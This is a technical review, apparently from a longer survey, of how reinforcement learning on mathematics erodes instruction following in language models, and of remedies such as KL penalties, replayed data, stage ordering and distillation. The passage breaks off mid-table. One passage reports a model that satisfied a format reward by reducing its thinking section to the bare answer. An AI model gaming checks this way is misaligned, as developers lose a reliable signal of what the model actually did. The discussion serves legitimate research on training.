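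The direction of the KL also matters. The usual penalty is large when the trained model gives responses that were unlikely under the reference model, but much smaller when it stops giving responses that the reference model gave only occasionally. In the example, going from $b=5$ to using the default opening every time would add only 0.03 nats. If a model complied with some instruction 5% of the time, stopping altogether would add only 0.05 nats, even if the trainer computed the penalty on that prompt. A KL penalty would therefore do little to prevent the loss that Wei and colleagues found after mathematics RL, where already rare compliance became rarer.

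### Does drift on mathematics prompts reveal drift elsewhere?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task alone predicts most of the forgetting, which seems to count against the coverage argument. They point out that a developer can measure and even influence this KL during training without any data from the old tasks.

Their RL runs had no KL penalty, so the correlation doesn't establish that penalizing a run's drift would make it forget less. A penalty could reduce the kinds of drift that are easiest to give up and leave the harmful ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues cite the same work as crediting RL's resistance to forgetting partly to the KL penalty, but that can't be right for these runs, which had none.

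The first-token measurements by Wei and colleagues can be compared more directly with the constructed example. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics RL changed the first token about 1.3 times as much on IFEval prompts as on AIME problems. In Qwen3-8B-Base, it changed the first token much less on IFEval, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.139 compared with 0.596 on AIME. In the constructed example, the divergence is 0.33 on prompts with the instruction and 0.09 on mathematics prompts. Neither real model shifted so much more on instruction prompts than on mathematics, so the example is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

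Relative to the change on AIME, the change on IFEval was more than five times as large in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as in Qwen3-8B-Base. So a developer who keeps the divergence on mathematics prompts below some threshold can't infer from it how far the model has moved on instruction prompts.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues repeated their GRPO runs without the KL penalty ($\beta=0$ instead of 0.05). The balance between gains on the trained task and losses on the other five benchmarks was similar except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. Those models' losses were in other skills, such as mathematics and safety.

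Removing the KL penalty made little difference in the more relevant runs, on MMLU and Countdown, but GRPO caused little forgetting in those runs, so the penalty had little to prevent. The ablation therefore shows that RL can preserve other skills over a few hundred steps without a penalty, but not whether a penalty would help in a longer run that does cause forgetting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested GRPO in a setting where it did forget. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, geometry and other mathematics, visual puzzles, and financial charts. They chose recent data sets that the models found difficult, because older benchmarks may understate forgetting if a model saw similar material in pretraining. The table gives the average accuracy on each task just after the model trained on it and again at the end of the sequence.

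| Model | KL penalty | Just after training | End of sequence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Yes | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Yes | 48.82% | 42.32% | 6.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | No | 55.90% | 44.29% | 11.61 |

The drop in accuracy was at least 40% smaller with the KL penalty in both models. In the smaller model, some of that reduction is because it learned 7 points less with the penalty and so had less to lose. The larger model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it, so the penalty seems to have protected what it learned. The paper concludes that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, because final accuracy rose in one model and fell in the other. But final accuracy combines learning with forgetting, so it can't show retention on its own.

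That result depends heavily on one task, navigation, though. The larger model's final score on this task was 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without it, while the smaller model's was 4.4% with it and 17.1% without it. The penalty's large and opposite effects on the two models suggest that repeating the experiment could give a different overall result. All five tasks reward a correct answer to a question about an image, so none of them resembles an instruction about the form of a response.

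#### A sweep in the opposite direction

Wei and colleagues varied the coefficient more systematically, but with the order of the tasks reversed. They took a model already trained by RL on mathematics and trained it by RL on instructions, with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Without a penalty, instruction scores rose and mathematics scores fell sharply. The weaker penalties only delayed the fall. At 0.12, the model kept most of its mathematics performance but gained the least on instructions.

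This is evidence against a strict version of the coverage argument, because the trainer computed KL on instruction prompts and a strong enough penalty still protected mathematics. The penalty's effect evidently spreads to other tasks through shared weights, just as interference does, and that mechanism doesn't depend on which task comes first. The drawback probably carries over too, since a penalty on the RL prompts resists useful changes along with harmful ones.

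The amount of protection a KL penalty gives during RL on instructions doesn't carry over to RL on mathematics. RL on instructions worked directly against the step-by-step openings that help with mathematics, while RL on mathematics seldom lowers average instruction scores, so the penalty would have a smaller and different loss to prevent. It might need a smaller coefficient, or it might mostly slow down learning in mathematics.

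The sweep does not show whether the penalty did more than slow training. If a run without a penalty reaches the same instruction score in fewer steps, and its mathematics score is at least as high at that point, the developer could stop early instead of using a penalty. Comparing mathematics scores between runs at equal instruction scores would settle this.

### Changing the reference, the estimate or the prompts

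#### Which model is the reference

Lambert notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier RL checkpoint. Replacing it during a run, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps, weakens the protection of the original behaviour. Suppose the default opening in the constructed example improves accuracy by only 5 points, with $\beta$ at 0.05. With a fixed reference, $b$ stops at 2 and compliance at 73%. If the developer resets the reference each time $b$ settles, $b$ can rise by another 1 after each reset. After three resets it can reach 5, where compliance is 12%, even though the model never moved far from its latest reference.

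A later reference model can also help. If a developer first strengthens instruction following with RL and then trains on mathematics, the checkpoint between those stages is a better reference than the SFT model.

#### How the trainer estimates KL

Summing over every possible response is impractical, so trainers estimate KL from sampled responses. If $p$ is the trained model's probability for a sample and $q$ is the reference model's, the simplest estimate is $\log(p/q)$. GRPO commonly uses $q/p-1-\log(q/p)$ instead. This estimate is never negative, and it has the same average because $q/p$ averages 1 over samples from the trained model.

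The two estimates differ greatly on small samples. In the constructed example at $b=5$, a response with the default opening contributes 0.31 to the first estimate and 0.04 to the second. A response with the rare opening contributes −3.69 to the first and 35.5 to the second. About 90% of groups of sixteen contain only the default opening. The second estimate is therefore far below the true value of 0.28 in most groups and far above it in a few.

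The way the trainer uses the estimate can matter more. If it subtracts $\log(p/q)$ from the reward, the update follows the gradient of the usual penalty. If it instead differentiates $\log(p/q)$ directly, with the samples held fixed, the average gradient is zero, by the same identity that applied to SFT on a model's own samples. The penalty then restrains nothing on average. Differentiating the alternative gives

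$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\nabla_\theta\Big(\tfrac{q}{p}-1-\log\tfrac{q}{p}\Big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\Big(1-\tfrac{q}{p}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log p\Big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p\big]=\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$$

This is the gradient of the KL in the other direction, which heavily penalizes abandoning what the reference model used to do. With the 20-point accuracy advantage and $\beta=0.05$, $b$ would stop at about 2.8 instead of 5, and compliance would be 55% instead of 12%. Two runs with the same reported coefficient can therefore protect instruction following to quite different degrees.

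#### Which prompts the penalty covers

The most direct remedy for the coverage problem is to compute KL on instruction prompts as well. This requires only prompts and the reference model, with no verifier or example responses. In the constructed example, again with a 20-point advantage and $\beta=0.05$, compliance settles at about 43% instead of 12% if a tenth of the prompts carry the instruction and contribute only a KL term, and at 69% if half do. A real model could do better, because training could now teach it to work through problems first when they come without the instruction and still answer first when asked.

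Luo, Wang and colleagues consider a penalty on old prompts impractical for large models, because old data may be private or unavailable and sampling from the old model takes a lot of compute. The first objection is weaker for a developer who has just run their own SFT stage, since they still have the prompts.

Phan and colleagues ran the nearest published test as a baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a uniform mixture of reasoning data and replayed general data, with and without a KL penalty at $\beta=0.01$. Scores were 0.1 to 3.7 points lower with the penalty on eight of nine benchmarks. The exception was a text-recognition benchmark, where the model scored 39.6% with the penalty, 38.1% without it and 39.5% before training. The general data already had rewards or example answers, so the penalty had little left to protect and mostly slowed learning. The experiment did not include a run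 with the penalty but without replay, and it did not test instruction following.

Luo, Wang and colleagues propose a method that needs no old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most during that task and penalizes later changes to them. On the sequence of five tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best standard RL method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. To apply this to instruction following, a developer could mark the weights that changed most during SFT, which requires only the checkpoints from before and after that stage. It is unknown whether this would work, because SFT changes nearly all weights and teaches many things besides instruction following.

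### Why reasoning recipes weaken or drop the penalty

According to Lambert, most implementations of RL from human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026. Its main purpose is to stop the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, which can lead to repetitive or nonsensical text. An automatic check of the final answer is harder to exploit in this way, so much of the original reason for the penalty disappears when a developer moves to RLVR. The drawbacks remain, including having to run a second model on every response.

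Published reasoning recipes mostly weaken or remove the KL penalty. DeepSeek-AI kept it but set it to 0.001 and reset the reference model. Luo, Wang and colleagues report that DAPO and GSPO, two 2025 successors to GRPO, remove the penalty to let the model learn more. Phan and colleagues describe the same trend and say the purpose is to encourage exploration, in which the model tries responses it would previously have been unlikely to write. They warn that removing the penalty could make forgetting worse. They also switched it off in most of their own runs, to isolate the effect of replay.

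These reasons all concern learning the new task, and none shows that earlier skills are safe without a KL penalty. The best evidence that they are is still the Nemotron-Cascade models, whose instruction scores stayed stable when they trained without one. But those models had just been through RL on instructions, so a model whose instruction following comes from SFT alone might still need the penalty.

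## How much does replayed instruction data protect it?

Replaying instruction data seems to preserve most of a model's instruction following, but no published experiment isolates its effect during RL on mathematics. The clearest measurement comes from a model that had lost its instruction following through supervised training. In RL pipelines, developers usually include instruction data as a precaution and report the final score without a comparison run that omits the data.

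Developers use four main methods, although the third relies on the order of training and replays nothing.

| Method | What the model rehearses | Loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss during RL | Stored text or example responses | SFT loss, added to the RL objective | Keeping the old data and choosing its weight |
| Mixed RL batches | Instruction prompts, with new responses | RL objective, with a checker's reward | A share of every batch |
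| Instruction RL as an early stage | Nothing once the stage ends | None | Later losses go uncorrected |
| Distillation from an earlier checkpoint | Instruction prompts, with new responses | Distance from the earlier model, token by token | A short extra stage and a second model |

### A supervised loss added to the RL objective

Phan and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as an early example of the first method. OpenAI trained it to follow instructions by SFT and then by RL from human feedback, using PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends. RL lowered its scores on several older language benchmarks, so OpenAI added a term for ordinary pretraining text and called the result PPO-ptx. In the notation used here, it maximises

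$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first average is the usual reward with a KL penalty. In the second, $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$, and $\gamma$ is the weight on that data.

The pretraining term reduced the performance losses more than a larger KL coefficient $\beta$ did. This fits the coverage argument about KL penalties, since the pretraining term acts directly on text outside the RL prompts. The model scored higher than GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, on one commonsense benchmark, but still scored lower in translation and on two reading-comprehension tests.

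InstructGPT's reward favoured following instructions, so PPO-ptx protected older skills from pretraining, whereas RL on mathematics puts instruction following at risk. Human raters' preferences hardly changed when OpenAI added the pretraining term. To protect instruction following, a developer would replace $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ with SFT examples of compliant responses. Each update would then make responses that obey instructions such as "no commas" a little more likely, however the mathematics reward changed the same weights.

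But SFT on stored examples can itself lower IFEval scores, as the comparison of SFT with RL showed, so a larger $\gamma$ might not give more protection.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent use of this method, in a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. During RL on many tasks at once, Moonshot added a supervised loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples to prevent forgetting and overfitting to the RL tasks. The loss matters more here than it would alongside an ordinary KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a fixed starting model, because Kimi K2's RL algorithm penalizes only the distance from the previous version of the model, which is updated throughout training.

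Kimi K2 scored 89.8% on IFEval, the highest of the seven models compared in its technical report, all tested without thinking. The report credits the supervised loss with substantially improving generalization but gives no scores for a run without it. Kimi K2's RL also rewarded instruction following directly, so the IFEval score can't be attributed to the supervised loss.

### Instruction prompts in the RL batches

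A developer can also keep rewarding the behaviour by mixing prompts with checkable instructions into the mathematics batches, as in the *Tülu 3* recipe.

The constructed example of openings shows why rewarding compliance can work better than a KL penalty. A penalty on mathematics prompts can only limit $b$, the preference for the default opening, and doing so loses some accuracy. A reward for compliance can also raise $w$, which measures how strongly the instruction shifts the model towards the compliant opening. With $b=5$ and $w=7$, the model opens with its working on 99% of plain mathematics prompts and still complies with "Give the answer first" 88% of the time.

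The timing of instruction prompts also matters, because GRPO learns only from groups with both successes and failures. At $b=5$ and $w=3$, most groups of sixteen still contain a compliant response. If the developer waits until $b$ reaches 8, compliance is 0.7% and about 90% of groups contain none, so instruction prompts would give almost no signal at first. Mixing them in from the start is safer, as is restoring some compliance by another method before rewarding it.

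#### RECAP

Mixing tasks requires deciding how much each should count. Phan and colleagues propose RECAP, which replays general data during RL. As training goes on, it adjusts the weight of each reward or loss, such as those for answer accuracy or correct formatting.

For each objective $k$, RECAP takes the average loss $\mu_k$ over the last ten steps, the average $\tilde\mu_k$ over the ten steps before those, and a measure $\sigma_k$ of how much the loss varied across all twenty. From these it computes

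$$c_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k},\qquad i_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

The convergence rate $c_k$ is above 1 if the loss has recently fallen, and $i_k$ measures instability. The last formula is a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights $\lambda_k$ that average 1 over the $K$ objectives. A higher temperature $T$ makes the weights more equal, and Phan and colleagues set it to 5. The calculation uses only a short history of losses, so it adds almost no overhead.

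The weights below are for four invented objectives trained together.

| Loss over the two windows | $c$ | $i$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 1.19 |
| Level but noisy | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Level and steady | 1.0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

Phan and colleagues describe the rule as favouring objectives that are slow to converge, but by their definition a high $c$ means recent improvement. In the bottom row, the skill that is getting worse receives the least weight, which is awkward for a method meant to prevent forgetting. In practice, replay may keep losses from rising in the first place.

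RECAP was tested on vision-language models. In the larger experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained for 500 steps on visual reasoning problems, with two kinds of general data replayed: locating objects in images, trained with an RL reward for accuracy, and text recognition, trained with a supervised loss. In the table, "equal weights" means the same replay without RECAP's adjustment.

| Training | Locating objects (LISA) | Text recognition (OCRBench v2) | Questions about photos (VizWiz) | Visual mathematics (MathVerse) |
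|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 62.5 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 54.1 | 36.1 |
| Replay with RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning data alone lowered scores on only two of the nine benchmarks in the full comparison. Text recognition fell by less than a point. The ability to locate objects fell more, but replay with equal weights prevented that loss. This replay also reduced reasoning performance, probably because the trainer drew equally from the three data sets, which left only about a third of each batch for reasoning problems.

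The model kept both skills with RECAP, though it is hard to see how the weights alone could have preserved them. After about 100 steps, many of the convergence rates were close to 1, and the least stable objective had an $i$ of roughly 0.3. At $T=5$, a difference of 0.3 changes a weight by only 6%. The weights may have differed more early in training. But an eight-point gain on VizWiz from such small adjustments needs to be replicated, and the published table doesn't report the spread across runs.

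None of the benchmarks measured instruction following. The closest measure was the format reward, which checked whether the response put its thinking and its answer between the right markers. By the end of training, RECAP gave the format rewards the lowest weights, because the model had learned the format quickly and then rarely got it wrong. The model still followed the templates about as well as one trained with equal weights. A model may therefore need only a little continued training to keep a behavior it already performs reliably.

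Replay also shortened the thinking text on reasoning problems from about 67 words to 27. In the MathIF experiments by Fu and colleagues, models with shorter thinking text tended to follow instructions better, so replay might help instruction following indirectly.

### Instruction RL as the first stage

Some developers train one skill at a time and rely on the order of the stages. In the first Nemotron-Cascade models, instruction-following scores stayed level after instruction RL, even though the models' thinking grew longer again. Wang and colleagues found that, on coding problems, instruction RL cut the unified model's token use by another 20%, while math and code RL raised it.

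For the next model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved instruction RL ahead of RL from human feedback, directly after SFT, for two reasons. First, instruction RL can lower scores for general response quality, as Pyatkin and colleagues also found, and later RL from human feedback can repair that damage with a negligible effect on instruction scores. Second, a model that has just finished instruction RL is a good teacher for a later distillation stage.

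The stages ran in this order:

| Stage | Approximate steps | Instruction material |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction RL | 180 | All prompts, scored by a checker |
| RL on several domains | 70 | About 15% structured-output tasks |
| On-policy distillation | 40–50 | Includes prompts from instruction RL |
| RL from human feedback | 30 | None with a checker |
| Long-context RL | 30 | None |
| Code RL, then software-engineering RL | 40–50 for the first part of software engineering | None |

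The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after instruction RL and 82.9% at the end. With 300 prompts, the 0.2-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Nemotron-3-Nano, the model most closely related to this one, used the same pretrained base and instruction RL data but scored 71.5%. The two models also differ in their SFT data and much of their RL, so the gap can't be attributed to the order of the stages.

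The stable score doesn't isolate the effect of putting instruction RL first, because the next two stages replayed instruction data. Yang and colleagues report no IFBench score immediately before or after the distillation stage, so instruction following could have dropped and recovered between measurements. The stages from RL with human feedback onward are more informative, because no checker rewarded instruction following during them and the final score was still about as high as it had been after instruction RL.

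Yang and colleagues' claim that human feedback does little harm deserves more caution. In the first Nemotron-Cascade models, the human feedback stage lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points while IFBench scores rose slightly. For the second model they report only IFBench, so a similar loss on IFEval would not appear in their results. They also changed the stage. It was short, it trained the model only with thinking switched on, and it was the only RL stage for which they report using a KL penalty (coefficient 0.03). When they included responses without thinking, instruction following dropped so much that the model could not fully regain what it had learned earlier.

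Putting instruction RL first requires no extra training, but nothing corrects any loss of instruction following in later stages. Putting it last would correct that loss but might damage what earlier stages trained. Yang and colleagues say the best order depends on the model, and they changed their own order between two model generations.

### Distillation from an earlier checkpoint

A developer who still has the earlier checkpoint can use it as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the current model, called the student, writes a response to an instruction prompt, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of the token at position $t$ is

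$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the instruction is "use no commas" and the student writes a comma. If the student gave that comma a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.001, its advantage is −5.3, while tokens on which the two models agree get zero. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage, so distillation identifies the comma much more directly. Distillation also needs no checker and works even if every sampled response breaks the instruction.

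This objective, averaged over the student's responses, is the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. It is the same quantity as an ordinary KL penalty, but measured on instruction prompts and without a competing mathematics reward. Thinking Machines point out that a developer whose RL code already has a KL penalty can implement distillation by using the teacher as the reference model.

#### Recovering instruction following in Qwen3-8B

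Thinking Machines tested the method in the experiment where training on company documents had lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score. They compared training on documents alone with training on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat data. The chat data paired *Tülu 3* prompts with responses from the original Qwen3-8B. They then distilled the original model into the one trained on the mixture, again using *Tülu 3* prompts.

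| Model | IFEval | Questions about the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 85% | 18% |
| Trained on documents only | 45% | 43% |
| Trained on documents and chat | 79% | 36% |
| Mixed model after distillation | 83% | 41% |

Replayed chat data cut the IFEval loss from 40 points to 6, but it lowered the model's score on knowledge of the documents by 7 points. Distillation recovered most of those 7 points. When Thinking Machines varied the proportions, at least 30% chat data preserved most instruction following, but no mixture kept the original score. Responses from the larger Qwen3-32B gave less protection than the model's own, and training only small added matrices (LoRA) didn't prevent the loss.

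Distillation started from the mixed model, which scored 79%, and recovered 4 of the 6 missing points. If the model answered each of IFEval's 541 prompts once, a 4-point difference is less than two standard errors. The published scores don't include distillation from the documents-only model, which scored 45% and would have been a much harder test. Replay therefore prevented most of the loss, and distillation added a modest, somewhat uncertain gain.

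The damage here also came from supervised training. After RL on mathematics, there would usually be less instruction following to recover, and the model might mainly have lost compliance that was already rare. A teacher that complied with an instruction only 5% of the time would teach the student to comply at the same rate.

#### Keeping the new skill

Distillation can undo useful training along with the damage. In the opening example after RL, $b$ is 5 and $w$ is 3, while the teacher has $b=1$ and $w=3$. On prompts with the instruction, the student matches the teacher whenever $w-b=2$. Distillation can achieve this by raising $w$ to 7, which keeps the mathematics habit, or by lowering $b$ to 1, which removes it. Plain gradient steps raise $w$ and lower $b$ by the same amount, ending at $b=3$ and $w=5$. Compliance returns to 88%, but the default opening falls from 99% to 95% of responses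 to ordinary mathematics prompts.

Adding mathematics prompts with a different teacher addresses this. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues used one teacher for mathematics, one for general response quality, and one taken after instruction RL and the multi-domain stage. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, because some of the later RL had shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics. In a run with only mathematics prompts, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, recovering the teacher's level.

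The stage takes little compute compared with the original training, because the teacher processes each response only once and generates no text. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by RL on mathematics, then distilled it into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the RL-trained model in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute.

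They even came close to the teacher's AIME score after distilling on a single math problem, with 256 responses at each of 20 steps. The gains from distillation can evidently extend well beyond the prompts used when the same approach works on other problems. Instructions are more varied, so a model that relearns to avoid commas might still ignore word limits.

#### After reinforcement learning, and without a stored teacher

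*Agentic-OPD* (2026) comes closer to measuring what RL erodes. It uses on-policy distillation to recover abilities that a model showed and then lost during GRPO that rewarded only the outcome, on tasks requiring tool use over several turns. In the most detailed case, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on a question-answering dataset for 500 steps, and saving a checkpoint every 5 steps gave 100 possible teachers.

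With so many checkpoints, chance alone can look like forgetting. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time throughout training, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 100 checkpoints solves it and a 95% chance that the last one fails. Sampling each checkpoint repeatedly would distinguish this from real forgetting. The paper also measures forgetting on the same kind of task the model is training on and scores only the final outcome, so it doesn't test whether instruction following declines.

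Self-distillation removes the need to store an older model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt and an example response, while the student sees only the prompt. The student writes responses and learns from the teacher's token probabilities on them. This method replaces SFT on the examples and replays no data, so it is meant to prevent forgetting rather than repair it.

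On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time when it acted as the teacher and was shown one. The example shows the correct call, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the reasoning was also valid in all 50 responses that the researchers read. The teacher's distance from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same examples.

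If distance on the new task predicts forgetting, as in *RL's Razor*, a student of such a teacher should forget less than one trained by SFT. However, the 0.68 nats figure is for the teacher, and the student's may differ. The prediction is still a reason for developers choosing between SFT and self-distillation on new examples to try self-distillation. It has little bearing on RL on mathematics, which already learns from the model's own responses.

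### What the prompts and checkers leave out

Training with an automatic checker protects the instructions that the checker can verify. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* trained its model on constraints that a program can check, such as a limit of 200 words. The model scored 82.9% on IFBench, compared with 70.2% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But it scored only 45.3%, compared with 60.0%, on Multi-Challenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and context over a longer conversation. The two models differ in pretraining and much else, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the training, but a developer who measured only IFBench would have missed the weakness on Multi-Challenge.

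A model can also satisfy a check without doing what the developer wanted. When Phan and colleagues rewarded a model for including a thinking section in a task about locating objects, its thinking got shorter as training went on. In one late response, the text between the thinking markers was just the four coordinates of the answer. That response still earned the format reward, so replaying tasks with that reward would preserve the markers but not the thinking.

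Most instruction checkers score only the answer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* ran its instruction RL with thinking switched on, where a 200-word limit makes sense only for the answer. When only the answer is scored, the thinking can break every constraint without lowering the reward. A few rewards do apply to the thinking, such as the penalties that DeepSeek-AI and Wang and colleagues used for thinking in the wrong language, but each covers a single requirement.

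Distillation differs here because the teacher scores every token, including those in the thinking text. It could therefore restore an earlier checkpoint's ability to follow instructions such as thinking in French or keeping its reasoning short. This would work reliably only if the replayed prompts contained such instructions and the earlier checkpoint followed them. General chat prompts seldom contain instructions about the thinking text, but a developer could add them, as in the fine-tuning on thinking-text instructions that a later section describes.

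## Do instructions about thinking text fade faster than instructions about the answer?

Reasoning models follow instructions about their thinking text much less often than instructions about their answers, but lower compliance doesn't mean that compliance falls faster during RL. When Wei and colleagues tested a model before and after RL on mathematics, compliance hardly changed for either kind of instruction. The clearest decline is in the language of reasoning, which RL can switch within a few hundred steps if another language earns more reward.

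### The gap in finished models

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, measured the gap by applying the same instruction to either part of the output. Their benchmark has 300 questions from mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning, each with one of six types of instruction: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON, write only in capitals, or use no commas. In one version of the prompt, the instruction applies to the model's reasoning. In the other, the model must write out its reasoning in the answer text and follow the instruction there.

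Six open reasoning models followed instructions about their thinking text 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% for instructions about their answers, and all six scored lower on thinking text. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had the best answer score, 78.7%, but scored only 25.0% on thinking text. Because "your reasoning" could also mean the worked steps in the answer, Kwon and colleagues tried a prompt that named the thinking markers. Scores hardly changed for the three models they tested this way.

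Compliance in thinking text varied by type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 had a perfect score on the language instructions, while every model scored zero on the JSON and capitals instructions. GPT-OSS-120B wrote JSON 75% of the time when the instruction applied to its answer, so it was able to produce the format.

A model can pass some of these checks by accident. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths GPT-OSS-120B produced without any limit, so that model should score about 20% even if it ignores the limit. The accidental pass rate is probably lower for the other five models, because GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote the shortest thinking text. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 ask for English, so a model that always thinks in English scores 27%. All six models scored above 27%, but a score only slightly above it is little evidence of control.

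Together, these two floors account for about half of the models' 15.6% average. A model that thinks in English and ignores every instruction would pass 14 language items and up to about 11 of the 53 word limits, which is 8% of the benchmark.

The word limit probably also widens the gap, because answers are usually much shorter than thinking text and so meet the same limit more easily. Length doesn't affect the capitals and JSON instructions in this way, since text of any ordinary length fails them unless the model changes how it writes. The zeros on those two types are the best evidence that the gap is real.

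Kwon and colleagues also told models when their thinking text had broken the instruction and let them try again. Compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Part of the rise comes from having a second try, and models often thought more briefly the second time, which helped them meet the word limit. The gain therefore doesn't show that a reminder gives much control over thinking text in general.

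### Why the gap doesn't show decay

Kwon and colleagues tested only finished models and took no measurements before RL, so their scores can't show whether compliance fell during RL. Compliance may already have been low before RL, because ordinary instruction data rarely mentions the thinking text.

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had no RL stage afterward. It still showed the gap, so a model evidently doesn't need to lose compliance during its own RL to score low. It could have copied the habit from DeepSeek-R1, whose thinking had been shaped by RL.

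To show that instructions about thinking text fade faster, a study needs to measure compliance in both the thinking text and the answer, before and after RL. Even then, a study that reports only the loss in percentage points can reach the opposite conclusion from one that reports only the loss relative to initial compliance. For example, suppose RL lowers the log-odds of compliance by 1 in both, starting from the *ReasonIF* averages and treating all prompts alike. Compliance would fall from 57% to 33% in answers and from 16% to 6% in thinking text. Answers would lose more percentage points (24 against 9), but thinking text would lose a larger share of its initial compliance (59% against 42%).

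### Before and after RL on mathematics

Wei and colleagues provide such measurements for Qwen3-8B-Base. They ran *ReasonIF* on the same three models as in their MathIF results, discussed earlier. MathIF scores the whole response, while *ReasonIF* scores only the reasoning. Each figure averages 16 responses to each of 290 prompts.

| Model | Compliance, whole response (MathIF) | Compliance, reasoning (ReasonIF) | Correct answers (ReasonIF) |
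|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 25.0% | 23.9% | 46.7% |
| After RL on mathematics | 25.3% | 23.5% | 52.2% |
| After RL on instructions | 43.1% | 39.1% | 43.8% |

RL on mathematics raised compliance by 0.3 points on whole responses and lowered it by 0.4 points on reasoning. Wei and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant, and the 0.7-point gap is far too small to support the idea that compliance fades faster in reasoning.

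The starting model was a base model without instruction tuning, so it had little compliance to lose, and some of its 23.9% was probably accidental. The average could also hide opposite changes. For example, if RL made the reasoning longer, the model might break more word limits while improving on another type of instruction. A base model also may not write separate thinking text between markers. The benchmark uses a pair of answer tags to separate the model's reasoning from its final answer, so this test only approximates what happens in a reasoning model.

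The last row shows that the test can detect a change. RL that rewarded compliance across the whole response raised compliance in the reasoning by about 15 points, almost as much as the 18-point gain on MathIF. Training on whole-response instructions therefore carried over to the reasoning, at least in a model that may not separate the two.

The published figures also suggest a rough explanation for why RL on mathematics changed compliance so little. Wei and colleagues report that 10.9% of responses on *ReasonIF* were both correct and compliant before RL. It follows that compliant responses were correct 46% of the time and non-compliant ones 47%. These percentages pool different questions and instructions, but they suggest that a model would have gained almost no extra reward by not complying.

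### When another language earns more reward

Language is different because many models solve problems more reliably in English than in the language of the prompt. A reward based only on the answer therefore favours reasoning in English, even though the language isn't scored.

DeepSeek-AI gave R1 a language reward to counter this kind of drift. Languages mixed most in the thinking text when the training prompts were in several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a comparison in which the thinking text's language consistency gradually deteriorated during RL without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

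*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tracks the drift in more detail. The experimenters translated GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, into five languages. They then trained three small instruction-tuned models on one language at a time, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. OLMo2-1B had been trained mostly on English text, while the other two had more multilingual training. Each cell gives the percentage of words in the prompt's language before and after RL, then the change in accuracy in points.

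| Prompt language | OLMo2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8 → 0.3 (+34.3) | 95.5 → 94.1 (+7.4) | 92.3 → 92.9 (+1.3) |
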